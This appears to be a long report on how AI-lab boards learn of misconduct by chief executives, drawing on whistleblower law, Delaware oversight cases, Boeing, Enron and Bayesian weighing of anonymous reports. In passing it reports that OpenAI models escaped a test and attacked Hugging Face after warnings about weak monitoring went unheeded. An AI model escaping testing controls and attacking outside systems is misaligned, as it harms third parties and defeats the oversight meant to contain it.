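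A channel like this would also tempt people to misuse it. An employee who wants to bypass the compliance team could add the chief executive's name to an ordinary grievance, and one who expects to be dismissed could invent an accusation. Before SB 53 passed, a critic warned in Out of Control's newsletter post *More on SB 53* that an employee facing dismissal could make a weak whistleblower claim and get a court to freeze the decision for months. But the routing only determines who reads a report first. The director can send a grievance back to the compliance team the same day and close an accusation that the records contradict. If too many reports arrive, the committee's law firm can sort them. A knowingly false report can still do harm, and its anonymous author will often escape punishment. The chief executive's best protection is that few people know about the accusation while the director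 checks it.

The same critic's objection about lawsuits is stronger. Quarterly briefings create records that lawyers for stockholders and others can use to argue that directors knew of a problem and did nothing. The critic expects companies to respond by following procedures mainly to protect themselves, and proposes keeping anonymous reports and all summaries of them out of such lawsuits while letting regulators see them under a court's protective order. The reports would go to an audit or ethics committee, which would pass only the important ones to the full board.

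Sending accusations against a chief executive to the committee is a good idea, provided that independent directors decide what is important. The proposal on secrecy goes too far. Attorney-client privilege can already cover advice from the committee's lawyers about the engineer's report, and the directors need that protection to discuss frankly whether to remove the chief executive. The original report and the log of who opened it should not get the same protection, because they would show whether directors ignored a warning. Out of Control is probably right that some boards would respond to this exposure with careful paperwork. But directors already have little legal reason to seek out bad news about the chief executive, and they would have even less if nobody could later prove in court that they had received it.

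## How directors depend on executives for what they know

Directors learn almost everything about a company from its executives, apart from the few staff reports that reach them. At a typical company, the chief executive drafts the agenda for a board meeting with the company secretary, an officer who often works for the general counsel, and the chair approves it. Executives' teams write the papers, which can run to hundreds of pages and reach directors a few days before the meeting. The executives present their own papers, and the general counsel's staff draft the minutes. The arrangement is practical, because the people who run the business know most about it and directors with other jobs couldn't write the papers themselves.

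Directors' dependence on executives for information lets a chief executive leave things out without lying. In the case of the engineer who found the chief executive's private copy of a model, that quarter's board papers might include a slide stating that the company had recorded no unauthorised access to its models. If the chief executive's approval counts as authorisation, the slide is accurate, and directors have no reason to question it.

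Safety committees can also depend on executives for information. In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of directors the power to delay model releases and announced that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor the chief executive's decisions. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of how these two jobs conflict. In the model, a company must choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive knows which group of projects is realistic. Directors have little time, so they can find the best project only if they know which group to study. The chief executive would pick a slightly different project from the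 one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in control. The events run as follows:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, on a scale from 0 to 1. More independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive.
2. The chief executive decides whether to tell the directors which group of projects is realistic. There is some chance that they learn it anyway.
3. The directors decide how hard to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they choose the project. If it fails, the chief executive chooses, with their advice.

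Informed directors give better advice, but they also gain more from taking over the decision, so they monitor harder. The chief executive shares the information only if

V₀ − V₁ ≥ I × V₁ × (b − V₁)

Here V₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty, without useful advice, about which project is best. V₁ is the uncertainty that remains after informed advice, I is the board's independence, and b is the value the chief executive places on control. The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right, I × V₁ is the added risk of losing control, and b − V₁ is the value of the control lost, less a small gain because informed directors choose better projects.

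Suppose V₀ is 1/12, V₁ is 1/36 and b is 4, in the model's arbitrary units. The board's advice is then worth about 0.056 to the chief executive. With a fully independent board, sharing information leaves the chief executive worse off by about 0.110, so they tell the directors nothing. With a board that is half as independent, the loss is about 0.055, and the chief executive is barely willing to share. Shareholders may therefore do better with a less independent board, because it learns more from the chief executive even though it monitors less.

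This result depends on the strong assumptions that the chief executive can withhold information but not falsify it, and that the directors can't punish the chief executive for withholding it. Adams and Ferreira defend the second assumption by pointing out that part-time directors may not know what information they need.

The model is about business projects, and its case for friendly boards doesn't extend to accusations against the chief executive. An executive who has secretly ordered a private copy of an AI model doesn't want the board's advice about it. The left side of the inequality is then roughly zero, and an executive who values control will stay silent unless the board barely monitors. A friendlier board would be less willing to act and would gain no information about the copy.

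In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose a fully independent board, which the chief executive tells nothing, only if directors have a good enough chance of learning the facts some other way. A working channel for staff reports would raise that chance, so it should make such a board more practical. It also helps to have separate boards for managing and supervising the company, as some countries do. In the United States, an audit committee partly serves this purpose.

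Adams and Ferreira conceded that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards, and later researchers have mostly tested the consequences. Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash found in 2011 that companies whose independent directors spent more of their time on monitoring committees were more likely to replace chief executives who performed badly, and manipulated earnings less. But these companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less, which fits the idea that their boards gave poorer advice. In 2015 Breno Schmidt found that social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with better investor reactions to acquisitions when advice was especially valuable, and with worse reactions when monitoring mattered more.

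However, Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay found in 2014 that companies became more transparent to investors after new rules forced them to add independent directors. The researchers in all of these studies inferred what happened from public outcomes, without observing what a chief executive told the board, so the studies are only weak evidence for the trade-off.

AI could make the problem worse. Ferreira and Li (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI system needs the directors' advice less, and so has less reason to inform them. In their model, companies respond by making boards less independent, which makes chief executives harder to dismiss. This result is theoretical, but heads of AI labs would presumably be among the first it applied to, since they can use the best models before anyone else.

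### What Delaware law expects of directors

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, employees, or outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. It doesn't rank these sources, so directors may rely on an engineer's account of the server logs just as they may rely on the chief executive's.

The courts have also given directors a duty to see that information reaches them. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to fraud. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company obeys the law. Lawyers call lawsuits over this duty "Caremark claims".

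Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in Stone v. Ritter, which concerned a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. The bank's directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though employees had failed to use it properly. This precedent would probably protect a lab's directors if the company had a hotline and a written policy but a compliance officer wrongly closed the engineer's report.

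Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made directors' duty of oversight more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results but hadn't passed them to the board, which had no committee or regular process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the stockholders' suit to proceed because a company that only makes food has to treat food safety as "mission critical". Courts have since applied the same reasoning to a drug company's compliance with federal rules and a car-parts maker's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

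A court would probably consider model safety mission critical at a company whose main product is frontier AI. This is especially clear at OpenAI. In return for permission to restructure, it agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The argument is harder to make at Alphabet, where AI is one of several large businesses.

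### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

The Boeing case shows what can happen when directors rely on a chief executive's account of a danger. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. Stockholders sued the directors.

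According to the allegations in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Boeing's board had hardly any safety information of its own. No committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk, and safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda. Managers raised safety when they chose to, usually in connection with production or the company's business. Employees had no channel for reporting safety concerns to the board.

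After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors got most of their information from Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman. He assured them that the plane was safe and disputed press accounts that Boeing had withheld information about its software. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors decided to postpone an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

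Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claims against Boeing's directors proceed in September 2021. She found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the directors set up no safety reporting system before the first crash and ignored red flags after it, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). She dismissed the claims against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Muilenburg remained in the case as a director, but the executives who did not sit on the board were no longer defendants.

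The stockholders had used board records they obtained before suing. Where those records contained nothing helpful to the directors, Zurn inferred that nothing helpful existed, as Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes. This gives directors a good reason to put safety on the agenda and record what they did about it. In 2025, Delaware limited most stockholders' requests for company records to formal documents such as minutes, so a stockholder may now find it harder to obtain an email in which a director asked the chief executive about an accusation and accepted the answer.

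The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, and their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from some of its employees. The allegations were never proved at trial, and Zurn had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could proceed. She called this type of claim possibly the hardest in company law to win, according to Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors*. Stockholders tend to succeed only after what Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, call a "corporate trauma". If a chief executive kept a private copy of a model and nobody had yet misused it, stockholders would have no losses to sue over.

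### Is a quarterly file a red flag?

It is unclear whether the quarterly file of staff reports under SB 53 gives directors the kind of notice a Caremark claim requires. The answer would depend largely on what the file contained.

If the directors receive the engineer's original text, which names the provision of the safety framework she thinks the order broke, it should count as a red flag. It is a specific allegation that the most senior executive broke the law over the company's most dangerous product. If the file instead reads "Irregular access request, research servers, low severity, closed", the directors could truthfully say they didn't know about the alleged violation. Since the law punishes only conscious failures, a vague summary protects directors better than a clear one.

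Directors who recognise a red flag don't have to reach the right answer. If they acted in good faith by having outside experts check the server logs, and the experts missed the copy, the directors would very probably be safe. Asking the chief executive and accepting the reply is riskier. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on an officer's word only if they do so in good faith, and a court may doubt their good faith if all their evidence came from the officer who was accused.

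Directors can miss a report even when the file they receive complies with SB 53. A board of six directors plus the chief executive might receive 60 reports in one quarter, most of them about trivial breaches of procedure, when each of the six has time to read only ten in full. If they choose at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them reads the engineer's. In practice they will probably all read the ten that the compliance team has marked as most serious, and miss hers if it is marked "low". The directors could cover every report in the same amount of time by dividing the file among themselves and reading ten originals each.

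### Who received the warnings at OpenAI

Two accounts from autumn 2026 describe OpenAI employees whose warnings about the company's security seemed to have little effect. Neither account describes an anonymous accusation against Sam Altman, but they offer some evidence of how far bad news travels within a company.

In the first case, two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures, according to the employees. The New York Times saw the emails, but its story, carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), does not report that they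 reached any director.

Altman may not have made the decision either. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that employees described the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as mainly responsible for everyday security decisions, and Altman as not deeply involved. OpenAI responded that it takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. But the two employees had already reached the top executives and, as far as the public account shows, had no way to take their concerns any higher.

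In the second account, five people told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to the directors as well as to top leaders, and that some staff had started raising concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The staff had argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

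If the five are right, OpenAI's directors did hear about weak security. AsiaOne doesn't name the directors or say when they heard. The timing matters because most of the board changed after November 2023, and members of the earlier board have said that Altman left them uninformed on other matters. What the directors did with the information is also unclear. They may have pressed management without success, or accepted its assurances.

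OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories, and doesn't store its models' weights in the shared one. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the attack, and outside advisers took part in the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A committee in that position should ask for every earlier staff warning about monitoring, in the original wording. If it asks only for an explanation of what went wrong, the executives who rejected the two employees' warning may help write the answer.

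### Learning without the chief executive

Directors can reduce this dependence by talking to staff themselves. They could meet privately with the heads of safety, security and compliance at every board meeting. They should also meet less senior employees, and choose them without management's help, because a chief executive would probably pick contented ones.

Directors need to choose carefully whom they meet, though. In the engineer's case, six people can open the record of the chief executive's order. A director who met ten randomly chosen employees a month at a company of 5,000 would have about a 14 percent chance of meeting at least one of the six within a year. If the director met only ten people in total, chosen at random from the 40 who know about the project, the chance would be about 85 percent. Some of the six may have helped make the copy, and the others may be too frightened to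 mention it.

Managers can fairly object that staff may use such meetings to reopen decisions they lost, and that a director who hears one side of a technical dispute can do real damage by taking it up. Directors can limit this risk by asking questions without giving instructions. The risk to the employee is harder to remove. OpenAI has not publicly linked Mikita Balesni's dismissal to the discussions with board members that Korbak and colleagues described, but a cautious colleague might still decline a director's invitation to meet.

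Directors have broad rights to see company documents, but they have to know what to ask for. A director who has never heard of a private copy of a model won't request the record of it. The independent directors could hire an adviser to decide in advance which records the board should see regularly. At an AI lab, these would include the log of every copy made of an unreleased model. The adviser, a security engineer who does no other work for the company, could compare the log with the list of approved copies each month and report any mismatch to the directors.

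This check would probably have found the chief executive's copy without an accusation. The two colleagues who helped had switched off the logs on the copy, but the servers that held the original should still have recorded the transfer. The adviser's account would be another target for thieves, so it should show only where copies are and never give access to the models. The check would miss anything that leaves no record. If the chief executive asked a researcher in person to keep a bad test result out of the board papers, the directors would learn of it only if the researcher, or someone the researcher had told, reported it.

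## How often reports about senior executives prove true

Suppose the engineer's report reaches an independent director who has never met her and has worked with the chief executive for years. The director would want to know how often accusations like hers prove true, but none of the main studies of hotlines and corporate fraud gives that figure for chief executives. They cover either hotline reports of every kind or frauds already confirmed, so a director who uses their figures needs to know what they leave out.

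### Hotline records

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and its figures come from its customers. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would receive about 80 a year. The median share of anonymous reports was 55 percent. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, gives a figure of 56 percent for the reports it handles.

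In NAVEX's data, investigators at the median organisation substantiated 44 percent of allegations, at least in part. The rate was 50 percent for named reports and 34 percent for anonymous ones. Investigators have more trouble getting answers from anonymous reporters, so the gap doesn't show that those reporters lie more often. At the median organisation, only 31 percent of them returned to the system to follow up. NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so the share of all anonymous reports that they substantiate must be lower than 34 percent.

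Substantiation rates varied widely around these averages, from 8 to 83 percent even without the top and bottom tenth of organisations. Nearly half of all reports concerned workplace conduct, such as rudeness or discrimination, and retail was the best-represented industry. NAVEX doesn't break the results down by the rank of the accused.

Its figures on retaliation come closest, since those reports mostly accuse a manager or someone else with power over the reporter. Investigators substantiated only 16 percent of them, compared with 74 percent of reports about misused or stolen company assets. The investigators may have sided with the managers. But retaliation is also harder to prove, because a manager who punishes a critic can blame the critic's performance, whereas missing stock shows up in the inventory. Part of the engineer's accusation would also be hard to prove, because a search of the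 servers could confirm that the copy exists but not what the chief executive wanted it for.

Some reports never enter these statistics. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School describes testing hotlines by reporting four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had some obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket. His experiment tested whether the channels worked, so directors can't use it to judge whether the reports that do arrive are true.

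### Who decides that a report is substantiated

A substantiation rate is the share of accusations that investigators confirm, so it is a poor guide to how many are true when the investigators work for the accused. Suppose 100 employees at different companies accuse their chief executives, and 40 of the accusations are true. Independent investigators with full access to the records might confirm 32 of them, while investigators who report to the accused might confirm only 10.

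The subordinates could also close 50 of the remaining cases for lack of information. NAVEX's method excludes such cases from the calculation, so the rate would double to 20 percent even though no more accusations had been confirmed. NAVEX also warns that some cases marked closed within a day are still under investigation in another department, where the hotline's managers may lose track of them.

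Honest investigators can also distort the rate. In *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch (2020) found that managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate secondhand reports, in which employees pass on what others told them, than firsthand ones. Compliance officers told him that secondhand reporters usually check a story before passing it on, and that firsthand reports are more often frivolous or personally motivated. But in later experiments, described in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) found that managers considered firsthand reports less credible because they suspected the reporters of self-interest. Secondhand reports may be more accurate, but managers' expectations before they investigate could explain part of the difference.

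In the engineer's case, a compliance officer could find the copy, learn that the chief executive had approved it, and close the report as unsubstantiated because the copy was authorised. A low substantiation rate for accusations against the chief executive would then falsely reassure the directors. They would learn more by having an outside lawyer re-examine each closed accusation against a senior executive, checking who decided to close it and which records that person had seen. There should be few enough cases for the lawyer to review them all.

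### Frauds that came to light

Studies of confirmed fraud avoid some of these problems, but they exclude false accusations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from a professional association of fraud examiners, analyses 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

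Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. Owners and executives committed 16 percent of the frauds. Their schemes caused a median loss of $475,000 and went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for schemes by ordinary employees.

These figures are a good reason for a director to take accusations against executives seriously, but they don't give the probability that any one accusation is true. Owners and executives committed 16 percent of the known frauds, which doesn't show how common fraud is among executives. That figure also combines the heads of large companies with the owners of small ones, and examiners' largest cases probably over-represent people with access to a lot of money.

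Staff seem to expose a smaller share of frauds at large companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In an earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with revealing 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators with 16 percent, the media and auditors with 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 6 percent. A later version put the whistleblowers' share at 17 percent of 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

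ACFE's figure of 43 percent is probably higher because it includes tips from customers and suppliers, and covers many small thefts that a colleague could easily notice. A fraud big enough to become a public case against a large company more often involves senior people, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to accusations against chief executives. But a study of public cases would miss frauds that boards dealt with quietly after an internal report, so the employees' true share may be higher.

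### Does the rank of the accused matter?

Organisations seem to punish senior people less severely, even after an investigation has found them responsible. In ACFE's cases, organisations dismissed 75 percent of employees who had committed fraud but only 52 percent of owners and executives. They imposed no internal punishment on 12 percent of owners and executives, compared with 2 percent of employees. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because nobody can dismiss a sole owner. The examiner was reasonably sure of the culprit in all these cases, so doubt about the facts is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

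In an experiment described in the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), accounting professors James Hunton and Jacob Rose tested how directors treat a report before it is investigated. They gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation that executives had manipulated the company's financial reports. The directors judged how credible it was and decided how much to spend on investigating it. They found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous and often chose not to investigate it, but they devoted significant resources to an identical allegation from a named source. They also found the allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations.

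This study is the most relevant to the engineer because her report, if true, would embarrass directors who chose and publicly praised the chief executive. But the directors in the study were responding to an invented case about accounting, and might be more careful with a real one. The accused were also always executives, so the experiment can't show whether directors would have treated a junior manager differently.

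A company's power structure may also affect how many reports it receives. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's research on the hotlines of more than 900 listed companies. Hotline use tended to be lower at companies whose rules made it harder for shareholders to remove managers, and at companies whose accounts showed more signs of managed earnings. Either pattern could mean that powerful managers discourage reports, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

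In the same study, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average company and one whose hotline is busier than those of five in six companies, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending material lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less in settlements. Directors therefore can't take a quiet hotline as evidence that the chief executive is honest.

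### Weighing one anonymous report

A director who has no reliable rate to look up can still assess a single report using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The rule requires three estimates, and the numbers here are invented.

The first is the prior, the probability that the charge is true before anyone has reported it. Suppose the director thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a chief executive like this one would take an unguarded copy of a model for private use. If the charge is true, there is a 30 percent chance that the board would receive a report like the engineer's, since few people would know and most of them would be afraid to speak. If it is false, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody would send such a report anyway, out of malice or by mistake. The probability that the charge is true, given the report, is then

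(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.015 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 44%

Among 1,000 similar companies, the charge would be true at 50, and 15 of those boards would receive a report. It would be false at the other 950, and 19 of those boards would receive one. Of the 34 reports, 15 would be true, or 44 percent. A director may be right to think the accusation is probably false, but a 44 percent chance of something this serious is far too high to ignore.

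The result depends mostly on how much likelier the report is if the charge is true than if it is false. In this example the ratio is 15 to 1. Other reports would have different ratios, as these examples show for the same 5 percent prior:

| Report | Chance of it if true | Chance of it if false | Probability that the charge is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| A vague complaint that the chief executive misuses models | 30% | 10% | 14% |
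| A report that gives the machine, the date and the order number | 20% | 0.5% | 68% |
| A report whose author appears to have a grudge | 40% | 5% | 30% |

Detail makes a report more credible because few people could invent it correctly. The most useful details are ones a director can check, since a liar has good reason to avoid claims that server records could quickly disprove. A long, vivid story that nobody can check deserves much less weight. But a frightened, truthful engineer might leave out checkable details, so a director shouldn't treat their absence as a sign of dishonesty.

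Documents strengthen a report if a false accuser would be unlikely to have them. A screenshot of the chief executive's order is only moderately good evidence, because anybody with an image editor could fake one. The reporter can help more by saying where the original record is, so that the director can have someone retrieve it from the system. Even a genuine document may prove less than it seems to. The phrase "personal use" on the order, for example, is ambiguous.

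A grudge makes a false report more likely, but it can also make a true one more likely. Someone who has just lost a promotion has less to lose by speaking up, and may now report real misconduct they had kept quiet about. That is why the probability in the table falls only to 30 percent. Since the director usually can't tell who wrote an anonymous report, a guess about motive should change the estimate only slightly.

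A second report can add a lot if it is independent. If another employee who had never spoken to the engineer sent an equally informative report, the probability would rise from 44 to about 92 percent. But if the second employee had heard the story from her, the new report would add almost nothing. The two letters about Barclays' new employee may have come from the same people, so a director there could not have assumed they were independent.

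### Checking the logs

The director's best source of further evidence may be the company's computers. Suppose an outside expert looks for a network record of the chief executive's laptop connecting to the server that holds the copy. The expert has a 50 percent chance of finding one if the charge is true, because somebody may have deleted it, and a 10 percent chance if the charge is false, because the laptop may have connected for an innocent reason. Since a record is five times more likely to be found if the charge is true, finding one multiplies the odds of 15 to 19 by five, making them 75 to 19, or a probability of about 80 percent.

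If the expert finds nothing, the probability that the accusation is true drops to about 30 percent, which is still a serious possibility. The drop should be smaller if the chief executive's staff had a good opportunity to delete the records.

This calculation works only if the log entry is independent of whatever prompted the report. Suppose that, of the 19 false reports in the 1,000 companies, ten are invented and nine come from employees who misunderstood a real record of a legitimate test copy. If the expert finds the same record the engineer saw, that rules out the inventions but not the misunderstandings. That leaves 15 true reports and nine false ones, so the probability that the report is true is about 63 percent rather than 80 percent. The director then needs evidence that distinguishes a private copy from a test copy, such as whether the safety team had planned a test and who has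 used the model since.

A director can make a similar mistake with NAVEX's figures. The 34 percent substantiation rate for anonymous reports already reflects the fact that somebody filed a report. A director who uses it as the prior and then multiplies the odds by 15 counts the report twice and gets 89 percent, which is far too high.

The prior is the least reliable number here, because nobody has the data to set it. A director who trusts the chief executive and starts at 1 percent would reach only 13 percent after reading the report, and 43 percent after finding the network entry. One who starts at 10 percent would reach 63 percent from the report alone. Directors who start with different priors could therefore still disagree after reading the same file, but further independent evidence should bring them closer together.

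### The case for caution

Directors have good reason to be wary of an anonymous accuser because they can't question the person face to face or check their history. Chief executives also make unpopular decisions that affect the whole company, so they probably attract more unfounded complaints than most employees. A rival executive might use the hotline to win a power struggle, and an outsider might pose as an employee. NAVEX's 34 percent could therefore be much too high for accusations against chief executives.

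False accusations also do damage. In *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Kuang, Lee and Qin found that companies facing allegations filed with regulators paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. Their findings also suggest that auditors get involved while an allegation is still internal. An innocent chief executive could suffer much more than the company, particularly if the press learned of an investigation.

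These are strong arguments against dismissing a chief executive on the basis of one anonymous report, but much weaker arguments against checking the report. Suppose a discreet look at the records when the charge is false would do one-twentieth as much harm as ignoring the report when it is true. The directors should then look whenever the probability that the charge is true is above 1 in 21, or slightly less than 5 percent. Even the trusting director's 13 percent is well above that. The threshold for suspending or dismissing somebody should be far higher, because a mistake would do much more harm.

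Anonymity is also weak evidence of dishonesty when the accused is so powerful. Suppose 90 percent of people who truthfully accuse a chief executive would withhold their names, and 95 percent of people who falsely accuse one would too. A missing name would then barely help to tell the two groups apart. Anonymity is a better warning sign in a complaint about a junior colleague, because an honest reporter has less to fear.

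Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government encouraged detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits, so incentives to accuse do not necessarily produce many bad claims. This is only indirect evidence about hotlines, since filing a lawsuit takes much more effort than filling in a web form and exposes a dishonest accuser to more risk.

Directors' own bias may be harder to manage. A director who wants the report to be false can choose a low prior, assume the reporter has a grudge and treat every missing detail as suspicious, and the calculation will still look sound. Before hearing the chief executive's explanation, each director could write down their estimates and which findings would change their mind. They should also ask what they would do if the same report were signed. Hunton and Rose's experiment suggests that many would investigate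 it. Rose proposed having an independent third party judge such allegations, since the directors' reputations may depend on the answer.

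## Outside investigations of a sitting chief executive

If the director who reads the engineer's report decides that it deserves more than a discreet look at the records, the usual next step is an outside investigation, in which a board committee hires a law firm to gather evidence and report back. American law leaves most of the procedure to the directors, and a chief executive can influence almost every stage, sometimes without doing anything improper.

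### Committee, law firm and scope

The board starts by handing the matter to a committee of independent directors. Chief executives often help recruit directors, so the accused may have helped choose the committee's members years earlier. Formal independence may not be enough. In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that a committee at Oracle, the software company, had not proved its independence. The committee had examined claims of insider trading against the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors. Both committee members were Stanford professors. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and two others had links to large donations to the university. Directors of AI labs could easily have similar ties, since many of them move in the same small circles as the people they oversee.

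The committee also needs the power to act on its findings. If it can only make recommendations, the matter goes back to the full board, where the chief executive may have a vote and be friends with several directors. The resolution that creates the committee should let it hire advisers, see any record and widen its inquiry without asking anyone's permission.

Next, the committee hires a law firm. The company's regular firm already knows the business and could start right away, but the general counsel usually decides which firms get the company's work, so a firm that wants more of it has a reason not to upset management. Hiring a firm with no recent ties to the company or its executives removes most of this problem. The new firm may still hope for work later, so the committee can ask it to agree in writing not to take any from the company for several years. If the chief executive suggests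 firms, the committee should politely decline the suggestions.

The scope of the investigation is probably the easiest part to manipulate. If the committee asks only whether the chief executive broke the access policy, and the policy lets the chief executive approve any copy, the investigation will end with a finding of no violation. Asking who has copied, altered or used unreleased models outside the normal process, and why, would lead the lawyers to the private copy and to the two colleagues who removed its safeguards. Broad inquiries cost more and can drift for months, so the committee can reasonably start with a narrow question as long as it can expand it when the evidence warrants.

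### Enron's preliminary inquiry

Enron, an American energy company, handled an anonymous staff report badly in the months before its bankruptcy in December 2001. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned on August 14, and the chairman, Kenneth Lay, replaced him. Sherron Watkins, an accountant and vice-president, promptly sent Lay a one-page anonymous letter about the company's accounts. She worked for the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who also ran LJM, a pair of partnerships that did business with Enron.

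Watkins was most worried about the Raptors, entities linked to LJM that were supposed to cover Enron's losses on certain investments. By then the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and had little to pay it with except Enron's own shares, so Enron's shareholders would bear the losses. She soon identified herself and met Lay on August 22. In her testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), she said she believed that Skilling, Fastow and others had duped Lay. Her letter therefore did not accuse the sitting chief executive. But Lay was not neutral, because he had been chief executive when Enron created the Raptors. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2006, but a judge set the verdict aside because Lay died before he could appeal.

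Lay gave the letter to the general counsel, James Derrick, and they chose the law firm Vinson & Elkins to investigate. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the findings of a later committee of Enron's board, describes how Lay and Derrick decided. The firm knew the company and could work quickly, but it had also advised on the Raptors and other LJM deals, and Watkins had asked Lay not to use it for that reason. Lay and Derrick saw the drawback but thought it acceptable for a preliminary inquiry.

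Derrick and the firm then agreed on limits, which the firm set out in a letter reprinted in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002), a set of law school readings. The lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or analyse every transaction. Apart from two Andersen partners, they would interview only current Enron employees. They got most of their documents from a lawyer in Fastow's division. Six of the eight Enron officers they interviewed before Watkins were executive vice-presidents or higher. Watkins spoke to them for about three hours on September 10 and did not know that the inquiry was limited.

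The firm's letter shows how much these limits mattered. Watkins had passed on a rumour, without first-hand knowledge, that LJM had received a cash fee large enough to recover its whole investment in the Raptors. The fees turned out to be far smaller. But Fastow and the chief accounting officer volunteered that the first deal in each Raptor had paid LJM at least as much as it had put in. This was very close to what she feared, because Enron could keep such an entity off its books only if an outside investor still had money at risk. The lawyers recorded that Andersen was comfortable with the payments, and they investigated no further.

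On September 21 they presented their findings orally to Lay and Derrick, who had approved the limits, and only afterwards briefed the audit committee. In a letter on October 15, they advised against a wider investigation but warned that the "bad cosmetics" of the deals could lead to bad publicity and lawsuits. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge related to one of Fastow's partnerships.

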